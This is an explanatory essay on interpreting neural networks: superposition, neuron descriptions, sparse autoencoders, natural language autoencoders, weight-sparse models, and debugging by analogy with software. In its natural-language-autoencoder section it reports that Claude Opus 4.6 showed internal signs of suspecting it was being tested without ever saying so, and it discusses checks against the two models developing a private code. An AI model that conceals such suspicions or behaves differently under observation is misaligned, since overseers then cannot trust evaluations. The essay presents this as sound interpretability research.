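If a residual stream had only two entries, with values (3, 1), a neuron that read them with weights (1, 2) would receive 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would change the stream's values to about (1.41, 2.83) and the neuron's weights to about (−0.71, 2.12), but the neuron would still receive 1.41 × (−0.71) + 2.83 × 2.12 ≈ 5.

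The same works for a whole model. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ the matrix that undoes it. Replace every residual stream vector x by Rx, W_in by W_in Rᵀ, and W_out by R W_out. Each MLP then computes

W_in Rᵀ R x = W_in x

as before. With matching changes to the attention layers and to the first and last steps of the model, every entry of the residual stream is different while every neuron and every prediction stays the same. (There are two small complications. The model rescales the vector between layers, and some of the learned numbers in that step have to move into the neighbouring matrices first. Rounding also adds tiny differences.)

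If the 212th entry of the residual stream stands for French, there is an equivalent model, with the stream rotated, in which that entry stands for something else. Directions don't have this problem, because a direction for French rotates along with everything else. All layers share one stream and therefore one rotation, so a direction can also keep its meaning from layer to layer.

MLP neurons are different because the function f acts on each of them separately. If two neurons have inputs (3, −1) and f replaces negative values with zero, the output is (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (2.83, 1.41). Both values are positive, so f leaves them unchanged. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), so the rotation changes the network's behavior.

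Researchers therefore say that neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. Olah argues that this makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. A neuron's number still has no meaning, because swapping neurons 5 and 900 together with their weights does not change what the model computes.

### Three features in two neurons

The second reason to doubt that single neurons have meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022, Transformer Circuits Thread) describes two opposing forces. The privileged basis pushes features to align with individual neurons, and superposition pushes them out of alignment because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

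The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. The best a network can do is to spread the features evenly, at 120 degrees to each other:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 has a value of −0.5 for both the second and the third feature, so it doesn't distinguish them. Neuron 2 has different values for those two features, but its value is zero both when the first feature is present and when no feature is. No label for either neuron alone would therefore be adequate.

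The network can still use the features. A neuron in the next layer can detect the second feature by applying weights (−0.5, 0.87) to the pair. Its input is 1 when only the second feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and f turns the −0.5 into zero. The signal weakens when features occur together. With the first and second both present, the pair's values are (0.5, 0.87), and a detector for either feature receives only 0.5. With all three present, the values cancel to (0, 0), and the next layer can't detect any of them.

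How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of cases. A network that tolerates these rare errors can represent a third feature without getting larger. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so training would seem to strongly favor language models that do this on a large scale.

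The negative readings in the table are realistic for many current models. These models compute each neuron's activation as the product of two numbers, called the gate and the up value, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing. For example, if two features in a two-neuron layer lie at 45 degrees to the axes, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration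 of superposition in a neural network, which was one reason they built small artificial examples.

### The cat, the car and the V

Much of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated features came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image recognition network. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Nick Cammarata helped make both examples famous in *Zoom In*, a 2020 article he co-wrote with Olah. In October 2026 he withdrew that interpretation. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread these examples and can study most neurons directly.

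*推翻一切！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the new reading in detail. Researchers used to study a neuron by adjusting an artificial image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. The network's training pictures contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images. Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to the way real pictures activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes its activation negative. They concluded that 4e:55 detects V shapes. Its activation is positive for pointed fox faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat, and negative for balls, round faces and wheels.

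On this account, the "dog neurons" respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether dogs or cars. Superposition would require some later neuron to recover the car from the combination, and Cammarata reports that none does. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest part of the network to interpret, and researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the network's architecture. He trained variants of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in these variants easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

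According to Leiphone, he then tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network again from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. If networks store unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, this one should have done so. Instead, all ten neurons were interpretable and covered more than the original neurons had. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

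Better architecture is a plausible explanation for the improvement in these image networks. Human concepts are most likely to appear in the last layer, because it is one step away from a list of categories that people chose, such as breeds of dog. But the last layer of the original InceptionV1 was just as close to that list and was nearly unreadable, so this closeness doesn't explain the improvement. It is less clear how well the finding carries over to language, since a language model has to handle far more concepts than an image classifier.

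Other studies of image networks suggest that examining single neurons misses some of what a network represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to the network's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for angles that had seemed to be missing, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This is compatible with Cammarata's finding, because a neuron can have a sensible description while a combination of neurons carries information that none of them shows alone. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* makes the stronger claim that in AlexNet, another early image network, explanations based on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) were both more complete and easier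 to understand than those based on neurons.

### Neurons that grow branches

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

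This explanation is weak on its own because almost any two things are related through enough steps. Leiphone describes a neuron that first responded to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. A person could invent a similar chain after the fact for any mixture of things. The explanation therefore needs evidence from training, where researchers can watch the branches appear in order. Cammarata says he has seen this wherever he has looked. Even with that evidence, someone who knows the neuron's original role and sees it fire today cannot tell whether the picture shows a flower or broccoli.

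In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

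These numbers are not directly comparable, since the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the original tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, so the unexplained 2–4% of its poles still amounts to between about 65,000 and 130,000.

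### Testing the neurons of a language model

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire published a technical companion on November 10, 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Another MLP, the shared expert, processes every token.

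They tested for three problems that could have made neurons unusable: a model might depend on many weak activations at once, a neuron might have too many roles to list, or its description might be too vague to predict anything.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the strongest activations do most of the work? | On each token, set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero | The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9% |
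| How many roles does a neuron have? | Trace what drives it and how later neurons use it, then group similar cases into "modes" | Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest |
| Does a description show when the neuron fires? | Give it to a judge model, which predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Does it show how strongly the neuron fires? | Remove the neuron, then put back activations simulated from the description | 73% of the restorable damage recovered, at high activations |
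| Can someone trigger the neuron on purpose? | Write new text based on the description | Stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The test for roles is close to Olah's idea that a variable's meaning comes from its use. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron the same way each time, whereas earlier researchers mostly tested whether the texts that activate it resemble each other. Some neurons still have several modes, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

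The 95% is not very impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. Most passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a judge can easily reject them. Passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains would be harder. If a neuron rarely fires, most of the judge's positive predictions can also be wrong. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. In a million passages, the judge would correctly identify 950 and wrongly flag almost 50,000, so only about 2% of its positive predictions would be right. Writing text that triggers the neuron is a more demanding test of the description, though it cannot show that nothing else triggers the neuron.

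The descriptions of neurons also work best for extreme activations and become less reliable as the activation gets weaker. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. In a program, a variable called "balance" means the same thing whether it contains 3 or 3 million.

A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) checked the first result on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The original test left the shared expert untouched. When the group included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

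The group then measured how many neurons other models need to stay within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families the group tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons for each token but are harder to read in full, even with a perfect description of every neuron.

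The router may also create some of the apparent tidiness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

Research outside Goodfire also supports the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds a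 fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B shows why a neuron's effect on the output matters when interpreting it. The neuron helps the model output "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the questions alone, it looks like a typical case of polysemanticity. An automated description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

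Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But facts are more spread out than in a database, where a programmer can correct a capital city by changing one entry. Making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly stand for related concepts.

### Potts, Hilton and Cammarata's reply

Some readers of Cammarata's essay thought it had changed the field, and one called it a major moment in the history of science. Others were much less convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their objections from an article in MIT Technology Review.

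Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. He had defended interpretability research in 2025, in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, against the view that it can never succeed in any meaningful sense. The companion paper, which came out three weeks after his comments, partly answers his first criticism, since it reports tests that other researchers can repeat and, as inneratom-ai showed, criticise. His second criticism still holds, because finding out why a model gave a wrong answer requires knowing the way many neurons worked together to produce it, and a list of their individual roles only begins to explain that.

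Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neurons that have a recognisable main job, while Hilton's is about how the model works, which also includes the interactions between neurons. Someone could know the meaning of every variable in a chess program and still have no idea how it chooses a move. Hilton's number looks like a rough judgement rather than a measurement, but the gap in understanding is real.

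Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both accept that many neurons have roles that people can find, and they differ mainly on how much of the remaining work this saves.

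It is also unclear how far the results extend to the most capable models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether it holds for models whose architecture is secret.

### Discovered roles and designed roles

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, each of those neurons has a role that a researcher could discover. It still would not have designed semantics, because nobody intended the role, documented it or took responsibility for keeping it.

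The difference matters when something goes wrong. A variable called "balance" may hold the wrong number, or a careless programmer may have used it for something else, but its name and documentation establish what it should hold. If a customer has 250 euros and the debugger shows 2,500, there is a fault, and the programmer can look for the line that caused it. Nothing comparable establishes what a neuron should respond to. When the neuron for "iy" responds to "do it yourself", the neuron may have made an error or the description may have been too narrow. A researcher cannot tell which from the description, because it only summarises what the neuron did on the texts that someone examined.

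Scoping rules let a compiler guarantee that no code outside a function touches the function's own variables. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a neuron in the first layer writes to a residual stream that more than 440,000 neurons in later layers can read. Tigges and colleagues measure which of them respond on a given text, but others may respond on a new text. The maintainers of a software library also usually try to preserve its documented behaviour in new versions, or at least announce when they change it, whereas no one promises that a neuron will keep its role after further training.

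Discovered roles can still be useful. Doctors rely on the discovered roles of organs such as the liver, which nobody designed, but they use tests with known error rates. For descriptions of neurons, researchers would need to measure how often the descriptions fail on texts unlike those used to produce them.

A software engineer might reply that large programs also behave in ways nobody designed. For example, when a database slows down for a few seconds, the services that depend on it may stop waiting and send their requests again. The repeated requests slow the database further, which causes more repeats. Soon the whole website is down, even though every service did exactly what its programmers intended. Engineers developed observability largely because of failures like this one.

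The reply fairly answers anyone who thinks that designed parts guarantee an understandable whole. It also qualifies Amodei's remark that our lack of understanding of AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", since engineers have long operated systems whose overall behaviour they could not predict.

An engineer investigating a failed website can rely on the meaning of its recorded values. A field called "retry_count" with the value 5 means that a service retried its request five times. The engineer can combine such fields to work out a chain of events that nobody foresaw. Interactions in a neural network are just as hard to predict, but the meaning of each value is also a hypothesis, which may be wrong for the input that caused the problem.

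## Supplying names for a model's internal values

Reverse engineers often build their own symbol table for a stripped program. After working out that a memory location holds a price, they name it, and their tools show that name wherever the program uses the location. Researchers would like to do the same for neural networks, but a large model has too many neurons to name by hand. They either use other language models to name the neurons or train a network from the start to have parts that are easier to name.

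### Describing neurons automatically

In October 2024 Transluce released descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, built on a method that OpenAI had tried on GPT-2 the year before. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of web pages and chatbot conversations, and keep the short excerpts in which a neuron's activation is highest. Do the same for the excerpts in which it is most negative.
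2. Show 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, the explainer, with the most active tokens highlighted, and ask what they have in common. Repeat this 25 times with different selections.
3. Give each description to another model, the simulator, together with new excerpts. The simulator can't see the neuron and has to predict its activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, and keep the description with the highest score.

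The scoring matters because the explainer often guesses badly. For one neuron in the last layer, it produced these five candidates:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Pieces of words such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or doubts about quality | 0.08 |
| Specific technical terms | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

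Stability is a natural guess for anyone who sees the neuron respond to "stable", but it doesn't help to predict a response to "CAB".

Choi and colleagues described both poles of each neuron, so the 458,752 neurons have 917,504 descriptions. The two poles are sometimes related. For example, one neuron's activation is strongly negative for places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive for the word "east". The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

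To compare the method with human work, one of the researchers described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same excerpts, and could revise each description after seeing its score. The human descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. The simulator was trained on automated descriptions, which may have raised their scores, but they also scored slightly higher with a simulator that lacked this training, at 0.38 against 0.34. OpenAI's project had averaged 0.15, though with a different model and different texts.

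The automated descriptions are therefore about as good as an expert's, but both leave a lot out. A correlation of 0.61 means the predictions account for only about 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. The test is also easier than everyday use, because 20 of the 25 excerpts for each neuron are ones that activate it most strongly.

This choice of excerpts can hide a serious error. While using the database, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. Suppose such a neuron responds strongly to Bible passages, which make up one text in 1,000, and weakly to recipes, which make up 20 in 1,000. The explainer receives only Bible passages, because those produce the strongest activations. The simulator is tested on 20 Bible passages and five random texts, and the chance that any of the five is a recipe is only about 10%, so the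 description "Bible passages" will usually get a high score. But an engineer who finds the neuron active and concludes that the text is about the Bible will be wrong 20 times out of 21.

Weak activations also matter. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on an answer sometimes had activations well below the range the descriptions cover.

Since 2024, researchers have made the tests more demanding, as Goodfire did with Qwen3.6, but its descriptions were still least reliable for weak activations.

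### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features in superposition, a perfect description of each neuron still won't give each feature a name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find the features first. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which produces a much longer list z with one entry for each latent in the dictionary. The function σ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. A common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent, and the decoder sums the directions of the active latents, weighted by their entries in z. The b terms are learned constants.

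Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too many latents. This penalty is often the sum of the entries of z, and α sets its weight. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need the penalty, since k already limits the number of active latents.

The output is a list of numbered, unnamed latents. Researchers usually name them with the same procedure they use for neurons, in which an explainer proposes a name based on excerpts and the name is then scored, so the names can fail in the same way.

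The dictionary is a compromise between accuracy and readability. With no limit on the number of active latents, an SAE could copy x almost perfectly without making it easier to understand. A strict limit makes z easier to read but loses part of x. The training loss also doesn't fully determine how to divide the activations into latents. Suppose one SAE represents dogs using a single latent with the value 4, and another does so using two latents with the same direction and the value 2 each. Both reconstruct x equally well and incur the same penalty, but their dictionaries have different entries.

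### Repeating the training with another seed

A compiler should produce the same symbols each time it translates the same source code with the same settings. SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can check whether changing the random seed changes the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same texts in the same order.

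The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

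Some of the unshared latents had good descriptions. The table shows four pairs, with each description's score in brackets. The score measures how well a judge model could use the description to distinguish 100 texts that activate the latent from 100 that don't.

| Cosine | Latent in the first SAE | Its partner in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | A few characters inside a longer word, often not in English (0.56) |
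| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs (0.95) | Percent signs (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

Paulo and Belrose chose the first two pairs because the descriptions on the left were good and those on the right poor, so these pairs are not typical. They still show that a researcher who trained only the second SAE could miss a specific, well-described latent. More training runs helped only slowly, and with nine seeds about 35% of the latents still occurred in only one dictionary.

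These percentages depend on the set-up. Smaller dictionaries, longer training, and older designs that use a penalty instead of TopK all increased the overlap. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their test was looser because it compared only decoder vectors, and their dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones.

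The average combines two groups of latents. Many were stable and reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group was unstable and reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fired less often, and their descriptions more often referred to spelling than to meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

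Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents together cover roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. But each SAE divides that region along different directions.

This helps someone who wants to know which broad topics a layer represents. It helps less with debugging, because a rare fault may well depend on rare latents, which are the most likely to change with the seed. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the dictionary is reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs can function alike without having the same features. Plausible names prove even less, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others in which SAEs produced latents with plausible descriptions from transformers whose weights were still random.

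Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. Researchers still use SAEs on that basis. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* introduced another SAE variant and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

### Putting a whole internal state into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that uses no dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes the residual stream vector at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector in its prompt, in place of a word, and writes the text. The reconstructor predicts the vector from this text alone.

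Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, because the model had never been given one of its own internal vectors in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would probably be keeping track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries.

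The second stage doesn't use any summaries. The verbalizer writes several texts about each vector x, the reconstructor turns each text into an estimate x̂, and the training favours the texts that lead to the smallest error, ‖x − x̂‖². The reconstructor improves at the same time. To measure the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculate the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

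A reconstructor that always output the average vector x̄, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best texts leave out about a fifth of the variation.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the text means what it seems to mean, since the two models could develop a private code. For example, the order of the paragraphs could carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. The score fell only a little, so the text's ordinary meaning probably carries most of the information.

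The texts still contain many false statements. One described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a source that was not in it. Training did not make such errors rarer. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and a statement that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once.

Researchers can check the NLA's statements about the input by reading the input, but they can't check its statements about the model's beliefs this way. Instead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's texts change when the belief should change, looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also appeared in two of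 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed equally common. This suggests that the NLA is detecting something real, although the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

An engineer can read an NLA's text, like a log message, without looking anything up. But a payment service logs "card expired" because a programmer put that message at the point where the code compares the expiry date with today's date. An NLA's text is written afterwards by a second model, which sees only the vector. Because this second model can reason, it may add conclusions that the language model being inspected never reached. The text is therefore more like a note from an expert who has examined a memory dump. SAEs carry less of this risk because their encoder is too simple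 to produce an invented explanation.

Such a note can still help researchers find the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned that language well before the answer started, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

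The method takes a lot of compute. The second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so explaining a single layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

### Training networks with parts that are easier to name

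All the methods so far start with a finished network. Developers can also build names into the network during training, which is closer to what a programmer does. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a language model with 8 billion parameters whose internal vectors have three components: about 33,000 concepts that people labelled in advance, about 100,000 that the model learned without labels, and a remainder. Each output token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and the remainder, and users can turn a concept up or down without retraining.

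On new text, the concepts supplied more than 84% of the contributions to the output. The named concepts supplied a smaller share, because this figure includes the discovered concepts, which had no names before training and are open to the same questions as SAE latents. Detection of the named concepts is also imperfect. Guide Labs reports a score of 96.2%, which means that when one text contains a concept and another doesn't, the model ranks the text with the concept higher 96.2% of the time.

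Steerling-8B does better on average than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two older models that used more computing power, and Guide Labs places it "within range" of models trained with 2 to 10 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B. But these models also differ from it in data and design, so it is hard to tell how much the concepts reduce its performance. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model without them.

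In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make a network's connections so sparse that a person can work out what each part does, rather than assigning names to its internal values. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

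The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts and connections, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

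The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model uses it to output the matching mark.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that this average must shrink as the list gets longer. They tried long nested lists, and the model closed them with too few brackets. Such lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Programmers routinely read source code and predict which input will break it, but there are few examples of this with neural networks.

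Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to explain, and some of its parts also have roles outside the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

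Since companies are unlikely to accept this drawback, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and trained mappings that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

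### Why a description is weaker than a debug symbol

When a compiler puts the variable "balance" in a register, the debug symbols record that decision, so the entry is correct for every input unless the compiler has a bug. Descriptions of neurons and latents, and the texts of an NLA, are hypotheses about meaning, inferred from behaviour on a limited set of examples, and each has an error rate. Steerling-8B's labelled concepts come closest to debug symbols because the label existed first, but training only makes it likely that the model uses a concept as labelled.

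Debug symbols can also be out of date, so a programmer who loads the symbols from last week's version of a program may see the wrong names. Many programs carry a build identifier that a debugger can compare with the one in the symbol file to detect the mismatch. If a company trains Llama-3.1-8B further on its own data, nothing marks which of the 917,504 descriptions are no longer true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seem to work on further-trained versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully.

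Errors also accumulate when an explanation depends on several names. If each description is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, an explanation that uses ten of them will have all ten right only 35% of the time. A programmer who prints ten variables can take their names for granted, but someone who reads ten neuron descriptions has to test the important ones on the input the model got wrong, for instance by changing a neuron's value and checking whether the output changes as the description implies.

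## Inspecting and changing internal values to debug an answer

### Debugging a small program

Programmers use a debugger when a program produces a wrong result and the reason isn't obvious. Ubuntu's copy of the GDB manual lists four things the debugger can do: start a program under chosen conditions, stop it at a chosen point, examine what has happened so far, and change something to see what difference it makes.

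Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter, works through a simple example. A program should sort the numbers it receives, but when someone enters 11 and 14 it prints "0 11". The programmer finds the cause in four steps:

1. Stop the program just before it prints and look at the first entry in the list. It is 0, so the mistake happened before the printing.
2. Stop the program at the start of the sorting function. The list there is 11, 14, 0 and the variable "size" is 3, although the user entered only two numbers.
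3. Change size from 3 to 2 and let the program continue. It prints "11 14".
4. Find out where the value 3 came from. Line 36 passes a count that is one too high. After the programmer corrects that line, the program sorts the numbers without any help from the debugger.

Zeller calls an explanation a diagnosis once it accounts for earlier observations and predicts later ones, such as the failure disappearing after a fix. The change in step 3 was an experiment that affected a single run. It supported the diagnosis, but the fix was the change to line 36.

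In the lecture slides *Fixing the Defect*, Zeller sets two conditions for blaming a value for a failure. The value must be incorrect, and changing it must make the failure disappear. Suppose a bank's program shows too little money in account 123, and a programmer adds a line that pays 45.67 into that account. The balance is now right, but the faulty calculation hasn't changed. Zeller warns against a similar mistake, "ignorant surgery", in the sorting program. Someone could make the sorting loop stop one entry early, which also produces "11 14". But any other part of the program that passes the right size would then get back a list with its last number unsorted.

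Each step has a counterpart in a language model:

| Step | Sorting program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Enter 11 and 14 again | Run the same prompt again, always choosing the most probable token |
| Pause | Stop at the sorting function | Attach a hook at a chosen layer and token |
| Inspect | Print the list and its size | List active neurons with their descriptions |
| Change one value | Set size to 2 | Set chosen neurons to zero |
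| Continue | The program prints its result | The model completes its answer with the changed values |

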